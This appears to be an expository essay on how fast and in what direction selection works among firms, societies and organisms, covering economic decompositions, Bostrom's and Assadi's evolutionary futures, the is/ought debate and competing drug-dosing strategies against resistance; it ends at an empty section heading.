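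If conditions alternate, the final result depends on the average of ln(wA/wB) over the whole period. Suppose boom years and slump years alternate, and yards that borrow heavily have a relative fitness of 1.5 in booms and 0.6 in slumps. Every two years the borrowers' odds are multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so they slowly die out, even though the average of the two fitness values is 1.05, which looks like a 5% advantage. Starting from half the industry, they would be down to 1% in about 87 years. An adviser who counted yards at the end of the first boom would find that borrowers had risen from 50% to 60%, and might recommend easier credit.

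Even a steady rise in a method's share doesn't show that selection caused it. Suppose no yard ever closes, but managers visit each other at random, and one in twenty of those who see the new method adopts it. Its share then follows almost the same S-shaped curve as it would under selection with a 5% fitness advantage. An investigator has to follow individual yards to tell copying from selection.

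### Penrose and Alchian

Edith Penrose objected that biological analogies leave out deliberate human decisions, which is partly a point about this difference. She argued in her 1952 article that any explanation of an industry has to include managers' search for profits. She also thought that treating innovations as chance mutations left them unexplained. One consequence, noted in Liberty Matters (2017), is that somebody has to discover a profitable strategy before the market can select it.

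Her objection was also political. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, points out that later commentators have mostly ignored this part of her article. She warned that leaving firms' growth to the laws of nature diverts attention from ethics and public policy and gives it an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability". In a footnote she cited Hofstadter's book, which quotes John D. Rockefeller comparing the growth of a large business to a prize rose that can flower only if the gardener sacrifices the early buds around it. (A gardener who picks which buds to cut seems a poor example of a process that runs without human decisions.)

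Alchian, whose theory was Penrose's main target, replied in 1953 that his argument did not need the biological analogy. According to *One analogy can hide another*, he said that readers of an early draft without the analogy had urged him to add it to help readers understand the argument. Penrose had also argued that an economist who could predict which firms would survive would have to know how to make a profit. Gojon (2023) describes Alchian as brushing this criticism off. Alchian answered that one can know the conditions for survival without knowing how to meet them, much as a spectator can know that the fastest runner will win without being able to run.

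Alchian's reply successfully defends his logic, since bankruptcies can change an industry even if no manager changes anything. But Penrose's objection still matters for how fast selection works. If most managers respond to a wage rise within a year and bankruptcies take ten, selection explains little of what happens in the first decade. Penrose became less hostile to evolutionary thinking later in life, and told Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

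### Organisations that cannot change

Sociologists who study organisational ecology, the births and deaths of organisations in large populations, took nearly the opposite view from Penrose. Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, argued that organisations are under such strong pressure to stay as they are that models of competition and selection describe them better than models of adaptation. In the classical form of the theory, as Singh and Lumsden (1990) state it in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, organisations resist change once founded, so populations change mainly because new organisations open and old ones close.

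In 1984 Hannan and Freeman argued that selection might even favour organisations that resist change. Customers and investors want reliable products and proper accounts, and an organisation can supply these only if it does things the same way each time. These routines also make it hard to change. As an organisation ages, its staff learn their roles and its customers get to know it, so older organisations should be more rigid and less likely to fail.

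Singh and Lumsden find that most of the evidence shows higher failure rates among young organisations. But this pattern could appear even if no organisation became more reliable with age. Suppose 100 new shipyards open, half of them frail, with a 40% chance of closing each year, and half sturdy, with a 5% chance. In the first year, 22.5% of them close. Five years later, most of the frail yards have gone and the annual rate has fallen to about 8%, although each surviving yard is as likely to close as when it opened. Singh and Lumsden mention that Hannan still found that failure declined with age in models that allow for such hidden differences.

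Inertia is also a matter of degree. Researchers in this field later gave changes within existing organisations about as much weight as openings and closures. Even a rigid organisation may change some things easily, as when a shipyard buys a better crane without changing who reports to whom.

### Where productivity growth comes from

Economists can measure how much of an industry's improvement comes from replacement. They follow individual plants or firms between two years and split the change in average productivity into parts. In this invented industry, productivity means output per worker, and each yard's share means its share of the workers.

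| Yard | Share before | Productivity before | Share after | Productivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 55% | 106 |
| B | 30% | 90 | 25% | 95 |
| C (closes) | 20% | 70 | – | – |
| D (opens) | – | – | 20% | 100 |

The average rises from 91 to 102.05, a gain of 11.05, which has five sources:

- Within yards: A and B improve, which adds 4.5 at their original shares.
- Between yards: workers move from B to A, which was already better, and this adds 0.5.
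- Both at once: A improves more than B and also gains workers, which adds 0.05.
- Exit: C was 21 below the original average and had a fifth of the workers, so its closure adds 4.2.
- Entry: D is 9 above the original average, which adds 1.8.

Here, replacing C with D accounts for just over half the gain, and learning within A and B for about two-fifths.

In 2001 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan published the best-known decomposition of this kind, using census records of American factories from 1977 to 1987. About half the growth in total factor productivity, which compares output with all the inputs a plant uses, came from improvements within plants that stayed open. About a quarter came from new plants replacing those that closed. The rest came mainly from plants that became more productive and gained market share at the same time. When they measured output per hour of work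 instead, improvements within plants accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

The same economists got a very different result for American shops in the 1990s. Nearly all the growth in labour productivity came from new shops that were much more productive than the ones they replaced. But much of this shift took place inside firms, as chains closed some shops and opened others. This is selection if the unit is the shop, but Penrose could call it planning, because a manager at head office decided which shops to close.

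Replacement also tends to look more important when the period is longer. Over ten years, the decomposition attributes a new factory's whole lead over the original average to its entry, even if the factory was mediocre when it opened and gained most of that lead through later learning.

Other economists have tested directly whether better firms grow faster. Alex Coad reported in 2007 that among French manufacturers, a firm's later growth was nearly independent of its profit rate. In 2015 Giovanni Dosi and colleagues compared manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They found that a firm's growth depended more on recent changes in its productivity than on how productive it was compared with its rivals, and that most differences in growth had other causes.

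These results suggest that market selection among established firms is often weak. If a yard that is 10% more productive than its rivals grows only 1% faster each year, its methods would need 924 years to take over by growth alone, according to the table of spread times.

But selection also works through closures, and the evidence for that is stronger. Ryan Decker and colleagues found in 2020 that more productive American businesses grew faster and survived more often, although this relationship had weakened since the 1980s. The speed of selection varies with the industry and the decade, and possibly with laws on credit, hiring and bankruptcy, so a minister can't rely on a single estimate.

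### Group replacement in New Guinea

Selection among whole societies should be slower, because societies last longer than firms. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tried to measure its speed using anthropologists' records of warfare among small communities in New Guinea, from before colonial governments suppressed the fighting. They counted how many communities ceased to exist. In most cases the survivors fled and joined other groups. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups were lost per 25-year generation, depending on the region.

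To convert these rates into spread times, the formula can be applied with the generous assumptions that only groups without a useful custom are destroyed and that the remaining groups expand equally to replace them. The custom would then take about 25 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 1% to 99% of groups at the highest rate, and about 14,000 years at the lowest. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way, and that group replacement is too slow to explain faster changes.

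Each region's figure rests on only a few destroyed groups, so the range is rough. Modern states may also differ from communities of a few hundred people, but there is no obvious reason they would replace each other faster. By the time Yan Fu warned China that nations must adapt or perish, Japan had rebuilt its army, schools and government within a few decades. This was directed change, since it did not depend on earlier versions of Japan failing and being replaced. Yan Fu's case for reform may still have been right, but it relied on China's ability to learn from other countries and on the danger of invasion, not on nations slowly improving as weaker ones were eliminated.

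### Three speeds in one model

Most of the evidence above comes from settings where learning and selection operate together. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) separates them in a mathematical model. Each member of a population chooses one of two actions, and the environment determines which action succeeds. Members who choose the wrong one leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 60% of members choose it. A lineage that always chose it would be wiped out the first time it failed.

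At the start, the chance that the first action succeeds shifts permanently from 40% to 60%. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still choose the first action 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses by behaving wrongly, and count the generations until this loss falls to 1% of its initial value. They compare three processes:

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population improves only as the rare, well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
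- In Lamarckian evolution, members of the badly adapted lineage also learn and pass on what they learned. Each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour.
- In agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted lineage also generates one or more variants of itself. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator keeps the best variant, which then learns as before.

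Across 200,000 simulations with one variant per generation, Darwinian evolution took an average of 145 generations, Lamarckian evolution 22 and agent-directed evolution 6.2. With ten variants per generation, the agent-directed average fell to 3.9.

The spread-time formula shows why the Darwinian figure is so large. In this model, the loss falls to 1% when the gap in average behaviour falls to about a tenth, which happens when the adapted lineage reaches 90% of the population. The lineage's advantage in log growth per generation, which Lo and Zhao call Δ, averages 0.081 and replaces ln(wA/wB) in the formula. At that rate, the lineage takes about 141 generations to grow from 0.01% to 90% of the population. Lo and Zhao call the delay caused by initial rarity the "seed penalty". Learners avoid it because they can improve even if nobody in the population is well adapted at the start.

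Lamarckian evolution ranks ahead of Darwinian only under a condition. If λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes in each generation, the ranking requires

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

which is about 7.8% here. Below that, learning still helps at first, but it also makes the badly adapted lineage a better competitor. The adapted lineage loses its advantage and stops replacing the other, so the last part of the gap closes more slowly than under selection alone. The condition guarantees the ranking in the long run and for demanding targets. For a target of 1% it isn't necessary in this example, since learners who close only 5% of the gap per generation would still reach it in about 45 generations.

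Part of the ranking follows from how Lo and Zhao built their model. Agent-directed evolution is Lamarckian evolution with a search added, and every variant moves in the right direction, so it could hardly be slower than Lamarckian evolution. The model also has no mutations, and its environment changes only once. The results are in generations, not years. If testing each variant took as long as a round of learning, ten variants would make a generation 11 units long instead of 2, and the process that needs fewer generations would take more time (about 43 units against 12). Running the tests in parallel avoids this. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI, which says it used roughly 10,000 AI agents at once to work on the Navier–Stokes math problem.

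If the evaluator aims at the wrong target, the agents improve just as quickly by the evaluator's measure but settle on the wrong behaviour, and more variants only get them there sooner. Selection eventually corrects the population, because a lineage's survival depends on the real environment, not on the evaluator. But the correction is slower when the error is smaller. If the correct target is 60%, the spread-time formula gives roughly 200 generations for the adapted lineage to reach half the population when the evaluator aims at 45%, and about 1,800 when it aims at 55%.

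Lo and Zhao conclude that independent evaluation and human oversight must keep pace with AI systems that improve themselves. Their model supports the warning that the speed of improvement is separate from its direction. We can't use it to predict how fast real AI systems will improve, because Lo and Zhao chose the learning and search rates for illustration. In a companion paper, they study when selection favours artificial behaviour that benefits people.

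### Opposite advice from the same speed

An estimate of speed can support either of two opposed policies, depending on what else the adviser believes.

| Selection is | Advice | Further premise the advice needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Leave the market alone | What wins is what the public wants, and the losses along the way are bearable |
| Fast | Intervene at once | What wins is harmful, and the change is hard to undo once the losers have gone |
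| Slow | Be patient | The process is going the right way, and conditions will hold long enough for it to finish |
| Slow | Plan | Officials can recognise a better design and spread it sooner than selection would |

Friedman's defence of profit maximisation belongs in the top row because it works only if firms that fail to maximise profits disappear before conditions change. Geoffrey Manne and Todd Zywicki draw implications for regulation from Alchian's theory in a working paper whose abstract appears in *Armen Alchian, behavioural economics and the firm* (2014). They argue that firms and other institutions constrain people's biases in ways that behavioural economists often misunderstand. If someone used this argument against protecting bank customers, it would matter whether a bank that exploits its customers' mistakes loses business within a year or a generation.

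Yan Fu's urgency and Katō's patience also depended on how fast each thought selection worked. Ritchie could agree with Katō that it was slow and still want Parliament to act rather than wait for bad institutions to die out.

The case for acting early is stronger when selection is faster. Suppose 10% of shipyards dump waste paint in the river, and the ministry takes eight years to notice and pass a law. If dumping gives a yard a 50% advantage each year, 74% of yards will be dumping by then, and most of the clean ones may have closed. If the advantage is 5%, the share will be 14%, and the ministry will have time to test a fine in one port before extending it to the others.

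Now suppose the new practice is a safer way of welding, with the same two advantages. At the faster rate, most yards adopt it within eight years even if the ministry does nothing. At the slower rate, the ministry has a reason to pay for training if its engineers are right that the welds are safer.

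## Whether selection has a direction, and whether the direction is good

It was clear from the start whether paint dumping and safer welding were worth spreading. People who argue from evolution often skip that judgement because they believe that selection generally makes things better, or that it generally makes them worse.

### Progress, degeneration or neither

Spencer believed in a law of progress before he had read Darwin. In his 1857 essay *Progress*, he argued that whatever develops moves from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous, meaning from a uniform whole to one with many different parts. His model was the embryo, which starts out almost uniform and grows distinct tissues and organs. He saw the same change in the Earth, species, governments, languages and arts. He set out to define progress without mentioning human happiness, but he ended up calling it a "beneficent necessity".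 His definition doesn't justify calling progress beneficent, since an army with forty ranks is more heterogeneous than one with four but not necessarily better.

The British zoologist Lankester thought that selection could simplify an animal. In *Degeneration*, a lecture he gave in 1879 and published the next year, he complained that naturalists expected selection only to improve an animal or leave it unchanged. He defined degeneration as a gradual change of structure that fits an organism to less varied and less complex conditions of life. A young barnacle swims like a young shrimp, then fixes its head to a piece of wood, loses its organs of sight and touch, and spends the rest of its life sweeping food into its mouth with its legs. A young sea squirt looks like a tadpole and has a brain, an eye and the beginnings of a backbone, but the adult is a leathery bag stuck to a rock. Lankester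 thought that animals usually degenerate when food and safety become easy to get.

Zoologists recognised these cases only by studying the larvae. The anatomist Georges Cuvier had classed barnacles with mussels and snails before anyone had studied barnacle larvae. Lankester concluded that degeneration may be more common than it appears, since a species can lose its larval stage. That is a fair inference, but it also let him count sponges, corals and starfish as degenerate without any evidence from larvae.

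He then warned his audience that Europeans were "as likely to degenerate as to progress", and might sink into comfort and superstition as the sea squirt sinks onto its rock. His remedy was science, which would show people what caused progress and decline so that they could pursue one and avoid the other. Legislators could therefore take Lankester's law as a reason to fund laboratories, whereas Spencer's had given them a reason not to intervene. But Lankester's human examples, such as the decline of sculpture since ancient Greece, had no obvious connection with natural selection. His ranking of animals was also a ranking only by complexity, and a barnacle, though low on that scale, is very fit on a rocky shore.

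The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that there was any general trend. In *Full House* (1996) he compared the history of life to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk ends up in the gutter even if each step is equally likely to go either way, because only the wall stops him. Living things likewise cannot be simpler than some minimum, and they started near it.

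Suppose 80 lineages all start at complexity 1, the lowest possible. In each period, half the lineages at each level go up one level and half go down, except that at level 1 the other half stay where they are. After three periods, 30 are at level 1, 30 at level 2, 10 at level 3 and 10 at level 4. The average has doubled and the maximum has risen to 4, although the only bias towards complexity is that lineages can't fall below level 1. Gould pointed out that bacteria are still the most common form of life. He also cited work by Daniel McShea, who compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors, well above the minimum complexity, and found that increases in complexity were no more common than decreases.

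Gould had argued in an earlier book, *Wonderful Life* (1989), that if we could replay the history of life from the beginning, humans would almost certainly not appear. Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist, replied that evolution repeatedly produces similar results. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases of convergence, in which unrelated lineages evolve similar features, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. He concluded that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

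Convergence is strong evidence that some problems have few good solutions. It is weaker evidence about intelligence like ours, which has evolved only once on Earth. It also doesn't restore Spencer's idea of progress, because animals have repeatedly evolved into simplified parasites such as tapeworms, and repetition doesn't make an outcome good.

### What Fisher's theorem leaves out

The nearest thing in evolutionary theory to a law of improvement comes from the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, states that selection raises a population's fitness at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. In the simple model with two types that copy themselves exactly, the rule for one round is

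rise in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

If half the population has a fitness of 1.1 and half has 1.0, the average is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025, so the average rises by 0.0025/1.05, or about 0.0024. A variance cannot be negative, so selection appears never to make things worse.

For decades many geneticists read Fisher's theorem as saying that average fitness always rises, and then found exceptions. In 1972 George Price showed that Fisher had meant it to describe only the part of the change in fitness that selection causes directly while the environment stays the same. Fisher thought that what he called the deterioration of the environment, which included improvements in a species' competitors, worked against this gain. He knew the two must roughly cancel over long periods, since most species do not keep growing faster and faster.

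The environment can also deteriorate because of the very trait that selection is spreading. Suppose fishing crews share a bay in pairs, with a new partner each season, and each crew either keeps to a modest catch or overfishes. Two modest crews get a payoff of 3 each, and two that overfish get 1 each. If only one overfishes, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Game theorists call a game with this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Let the payoff be the number of crews that follow a crew's practice in the next season, counting itself. If c is the share of modest crews, the averages are

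modest: 3c

overfishing: 5c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 4c

Overfishing always pays better, by 1 + c. Starting with 1% of crews overfishing, the population changes as follows.

| Season | Modest crews | Payoff to modest crews | Payoff to overfishing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
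| 13 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Selection favours the practice with the higher payoff in every season, yet the average payoff falls from about 3 to about 1. Fisher's theorem holds throughout this decline. If each practice's payoff had stayed at its season 8 level, the shift towards overfishing would have raised the average from 2.40 to 2.66 in season 9. But the shift also gave every crew worse partners, so the average fell to 2.08.

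With the same four payoffs, selection can also raise the crews' average earnings. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in computer tournaments around 1980, in which the same players met repeatedly. Suppose each pair of crews stays together for ten seasons, and some crews play tit for tat. They start with a modest catch and then copy whatever their partner did last. Over the ten seasons, two tit-for-tat crews earn 30 each, and two crews that always overfish earn 10 each. When the two types are paired, the tit-for-tat crew earns 9 and the other earns 14. Tit for tat then spreads as soon as more than about 6% of crews use it, and the average climbs towards 3 a season. So an adviser who knows the payoffs still has to find out whether the crews will meet again.

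### Futures that nobody would choose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to the distant future in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argued that we can't assume evolution will go on producing things we value just because it has produced consciousness, love and music so far. He imagined a time when minds run on computers and can be copied. Some might hand over one mental task after another to efficient standard modules until no conscious being was left, though technology would still flourish. In a milder scenario, the minds stay conscious but only work. Play and humour may once have helped people show off their abilities, but a mind that can prove its abilities by inspection would have no competitive reason to play or joke.

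The disadvantage need not be large. If giving up music let a lineage grow 1% faster in each generation, a small unmusical minority could take over within about a thousand generations, which could pass quickly for software.

Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed what the environment rewards, so that beings with worthwhile lives did at least as well as those that only copied themselves. That would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) wrote that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but argued that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not.

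Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asks in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* how likely an evolutionary future is, which he defines as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

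Many modern practices seem to persist without providing any competitive advantage. Assadi mentions the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure is temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, but that margin could disappear if wealth stops growing and population keeps rising. And if technology stops changing, selection will have time to eliminate practices that provide no advantage.

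He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though, and one that lasted a million years would still cover only a small part of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.
- Strong coordination among independent actors could do the same job. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves.
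- A strong advantage for defence would let a group ignore its competitors. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet sail there.

States find it harder than fishers do to hold each other to their promises. Assadi describes a programming contest, run with a nuclear disarmament group, in which entrants had to write inspection software that looked legitimate but gave false results. The winning program approved fake warheads that contained hardly any nuclear material.

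If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing must accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5), or 19% after allowing for a 10% chance that humanity dies out first. Assadi does not recommend particular numbers, but argues that people need a lot of confidence about the future to dismiss the possibility.

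The minimum depends on Assadi's explicit assumption that nothing else could prevent such a future. But competition could also lead by luck to a future most people would have chosen, and by his definition that would not be an evolutionary future.

A future that nobody chose may still be good. Without farming, for example, there would have been no cities or antibiotics. Assadi accepts this, and leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He argues only that fitness and moral worth are different properties, so a process that maximises fitness will probably produce much less moral worth than is possible. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the shortfall would be catastrophic or only disappointing.

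Bostrom's argument depends on selection changing what minds value as well as what they do. Carl Shulman has questioned whether it would, at least among settlers spreading through space. A group that cares about music could compete as ruthlessly as everyone else for a while and return to music once it was safe. This would work only if a safe period eventually came and the group still cared about music by then.

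Prevention is also risky, because a world government could become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind any rival. Robin Hanson, another economist, thinks an unchallenged government might decay for lack of competition. Moreover, the more firmly someone believes that competition shapes history regardless of what leaders decide, the less reason she has to expect that a decision to stop it would work. So a reader could accept Bostrom's forecast and still oppose building a singleton. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination between states may be more promising.

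### Getting from facts to values

In the 1893 lecture that Yan Fu later translated, Thomas Henry Huxley urged society to combat the struggle for existence, which he called the "cosmic process". Huxley had by then defended Darwin in public for more than thirty years, and Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, thought this sounded like a recantation.

Huxley warned against taking "fittest" to mean "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae. He added that evolution had produced thieves as well as philanthropists, so both could claim to be following nature. A biologist might explain how people came to have a moral sense without giving them any new reason to obey it. Huxley wanted society to help as many people as possible become fit to survive, rather than leave survival to the fittest.

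He claimed that the struggle for existence is no guide to what is right, and that we should do the opposite of what it favours. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because if the struggle is no guide, its opposite is no guide either. When fishing crews meet repeatedly, for example, selection favours cooperation, so someone who opposed selection on principle would be supporting overfishing. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, the critic Leslie Stephen had a more practical worry, fearing that humanity would lose a fight against the cosmos.

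The American philosopher John Dewey answered Huxley in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. Huxley had compared society to a garden that the gardener defends against nature. Dewey replied that a gardener uses one part of nature, such as water and sunlight, to change another. Human beings now live in an environment made largely of other people, so Dewey thought that fitness includes being a good neighbour. His argument removes Huxley's division between ethics and nature. Huxley had partly conceded the point in a note that likened ethics to the regulator on a steam engine, which is part of the machine it restrains. But Dewey's reply works best in decent societies, because in a police state an informer may also be well adapted to living among other people.

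David Hume remarked in 1740 that writers on morality start with statements about what is the case and then slip into statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. The argument that selection favours large shipyards, so the government ought to help them, has the same gap. It needs another premise, such as that the government ought to help whatever selection favours, and few people would accept that premise once they saw it written down.

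G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, attacked attempts to supply the missing step by definition, using Spencer as an example in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "better" simply meant "more evolved", it would make no sense to ask whether a more evolved society is better. But people do ask, and they understand the question. Moore concluded that nobody can define goodness as a natural property such as being more evolved. Some philosophers object that the same reasoning would show that water is not H2O, since people could sensibly ask whether it was before chemists found out. Two terms can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. Even if this objection is right, Spencer would still have to show that goodness and being evolved are the same thing.

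Evolutionary naturalists, who think that human evolution bears on ethics, disagree about whether it can justify moral claims. The historian and philosopher Robert Richards argued in 1986 that evolution has made people care about the good of their community, and that this gives them a reason to promote it. Critics replied that evolution has also given people aggressive impulses, which Richards would not want them to promote. Michael Ruse accepts Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". He thinks evolution explains why people believe in objective moral duties, and that the belief has no further justification.

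Larry Arnhart, an American political scientist, holds that the good is what is desirable for human beings, and that evolution has given them about twenty natural desires, including those for parental care, friendship, status and property. On this view, a claim about what someone ought to do is advice about how to satisfy these desires over a whole life. Biology is relevant because advice based on a mistaken idea of what people want will be bad advice. The argument still depends on the premise that satisfying natural desires is what matters. Someone who thinks a desire for status is worth resisting will not accept that premise just because the desire is natural.

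### A Darwinian left and a Darwinian right

Arnhart used this view to defend conservative politics in *Darwinian Conservatism* (2005). In *A Darwinian Left* (1999), the philosopher Peter Singer had urged socialists and liberals to accept Darwin's account of human nature. Arnhart and Singer both say that people favour their relatives, compete for status and cooperate when they expect something in return. Both reject the hope that changing the economic system would make people selfless.

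Singer concludes that the left should design institutions that make cooperation pay off, and uses Axelrod's tournaments to explain how. He wants the left to stay on the side of the poor and the weak, and to extend its concern to animals. He says that these aims do not come from Darwin. Arnhart concludes that governments should respect families, property and inherited moral traditions, and should limit their own power, because rulers want status and dominance too.

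Part of the disagreement is factual. Singer expects that well-designed public institutions can extend cooperation to more people, whereas Arnhart puts more trust in family ties and unplanned customs. Researchers could compare towns that adopted a public scheme with similar towns that relied on families and charities to see where people helped strangers more.

Research would not settle other parts of the disagreement. Suppose it showed that a heavy inheritance tax reduced child poverty by a tenth and hardly affected how much parents worked or saved. For Singer, who thinks that equal suffering matters equally whoever's child it is, that would be a strong argument for the tax. Someone with Arnhart's view could accept every figure and still object, because on that view providing for one's own children is part of a good life and has value beyond its effect on work and saving. Evolution explains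 why most parents want to provide for their children, but not how much that desire should count against a stranger's need.

### Three claims about the winner

"It will win", "it cannot be stopped" and "it should win" sound similar but are different claims, as the fishing bay shows. Overfishing will win if crews change partners every season and nobody alters the rules. It can be stopped, because a fine of more than 2 per season makes modest fishing the better choice however many crews overfish. With a fine of less than 1, every crew still overfishes and pays the fine. Hardly anyone thinks overfishing should win, because even the winners end up with a third of what they had.

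Even an outcome that cannot be stopped may be unwelcome. A government that knows a port will silt up can still dredge it for another twenty years, or help the dockers find other work before it closes.

People who accept the forecast that overfishing will spread can reasonably join in, resist or redirect the process. A crew whose rivals overfish gets 1 by joining in and 0 by holding back, so it may overfish to stay in business even if it hates doing so. Another crew may hold back and go out of business because it thinks stripping the bay is wrong whatever its rivals do. The harbour authority can redirect the competition by imposing a fine or by keeping the same crews together for longer. An enthusiast who thinks the winner deserves to win will want to speed the process up, as some accelerationists do with technology.

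The best response also depends on who is choosing. One crew cannot raise its payoff by fishing modestly, but if all the crews do so, their payoffs rise from 1 to 3. "Our rivals will do it anyway" can therefore be a sound reason when a government acts alone but a poor one when it negotiates with those rivals.

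## Opposed evolutionary advice on treating infections and cancer

In work on drug resistance, researchers who accept the same evolutionary theory have recommended opposite ways of using the same drugs. The theory applies directly here, because malaria parasites, bacteria and cancer cells vary, multiply and pass on their traits, and so meet Lewontin's three conditions. The opposed advice that evolutionary arguments give about shipyards and nations may therefore not come from applying a biological theory to things that aren't organisms.

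### High doses and moderate doses

Doctors have long tried to prevent drug resistance by killing an infection quickly. In *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, Day and Read (2016) trace this approach to the German physician Paul Ehrlich, who told doctors to hit hard, and to Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, who said "if you use penicillin, use enough".

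There are two evolutionary reasons to treat an infection with a strong dose. First, resistance usually begins with mutations that happen when microbes multiply, so killing the microbes quickly allows fewer mutations. Second, full resistance sometimes takes several mutations. A microbe with only one of them may survive a weak dose, and its descendants can then acquire the others. A strong dose kills these partly resistant microbes before they evolve further.

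Read, Day and Huijben challenged this advice in *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* (2011). They accepted that killing more microbes means fewer new mutations. But in a mixed infection, sensitive strains compete with resistant ones for resources such as red blood cells, which limits the resistant strains' growth. Drugs that kill the sensitive strains remove this competition and let the resistant ones multiply, which biologists call competitive release. Most strains of the deadliest human malaria parasite share their host with at least one other strain. Read and colleagues argued that if a resistant strain makes up less than 1% of an infection, aggressive treatment could increase its transmission more than 100-fold.

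Read and colleagues proposed that doctors should impose no more selection than necessary. A shorter or weaker treatment might shrink an infection enough for the patient's immune system to clear it, while the remaining sensitive microbes continue to suppress the resistant ones. They wanted researchers to study even "heretical" rules, such as stopping the drugs when the patient feels better, but they did not tell patients to start doing this.

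### The quantities that decide the dose

Day and Read derived a formula for the probability that resistance emerges in a treated patient. In a simplified version, m is the average number of new resistant mutants that arise during treatment, n is the number of resistant microbes already present at the start, and q is the chance that any one of them multiplies enough to cause illness or spread. If q stays constant,

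probability of resistance = 1 − e^(−mq) × (1 − q)^n

Here e^(−mq) is the chance that no new mutant takes hold, and (1 − q)^n is the chance that none of the existing ones does. A higher dose lowers m, because fewer sensitive microbes survive to mutate, but it raises q, because fewer survive to compete with the mutants. Suppose a low dose gives an m of 2 and a q of 2%, and a high dose gives an m of 0.2 and a q of 10%.

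| Situation | Resistance after low dose | Resistance after high dose |
|---|---|---|
| No resistant microbes at the start | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Five at the start | 13.2% | 42.1% |
| Five at the start, but the high dose also harms them and cuts q to 1% | 13.2% | 5.1% |

The high dose is better in the first and last rows and much worse in the middle one. With these numbers, a single resistant microbe at the start makes the low dose the better choice.

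Diseases differ in the same respects. HIV mutates so readily that new mutants are a major threat to the patient, and Read and colleagues think aggressive treatment is probably wise for it. By contrast, they cite evidence that up to 99% of patients with resistant tuberculosis caught the resistant infection from someone else. A malaria infection contains about a trillion parasites when treatment begins, enough for every possible single-letter change in the parasite's DNA to have occurred already, so no dose can prevent those mutations.

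Doctors can also reduce the supply of resistant mutants by combining drugs. If one parasite in 10^12 is resistant to the first drug, one in 10^12 is resistant to the second, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one in 10^24 is resistant to both.

The last row of the table depends on how much of the drug a patient can safely take. Day and Read simulated an infection 5,000 times at each dose, in two versions that differed only in the dose needed to halve the resistant strain's growth rate, which was 0.45 units in the first and 0.6 in the second. The highest safe dose prevented resistance best in the first version, and the lowest effective dose did so in the second.

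Some of the apparent disagreement came from counting resistance differently. Peter Ankomah and Bruce Levin's model seemed to favour high doses, but they counted resistance as soon as a single resistant microbe appeared. Day and Read counted it only when the resistant population grew large enough to cause disease. In their second version, high doses led to fewer but much larger outbreaks of resistance.

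Day and Read also concluded that the best dose is either the lowest or the highest in the safe and effective range. Without any drug, sensitive microbes suppress the resistant ones, and an enormous dose would kill both, so the risk of resistance peaks somewhere in between. This rule may fail if the drug causes mutations. In *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment*, Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues (2021) found that an intermediate dose then gives the best chance of a cure.

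### Malaria in mice

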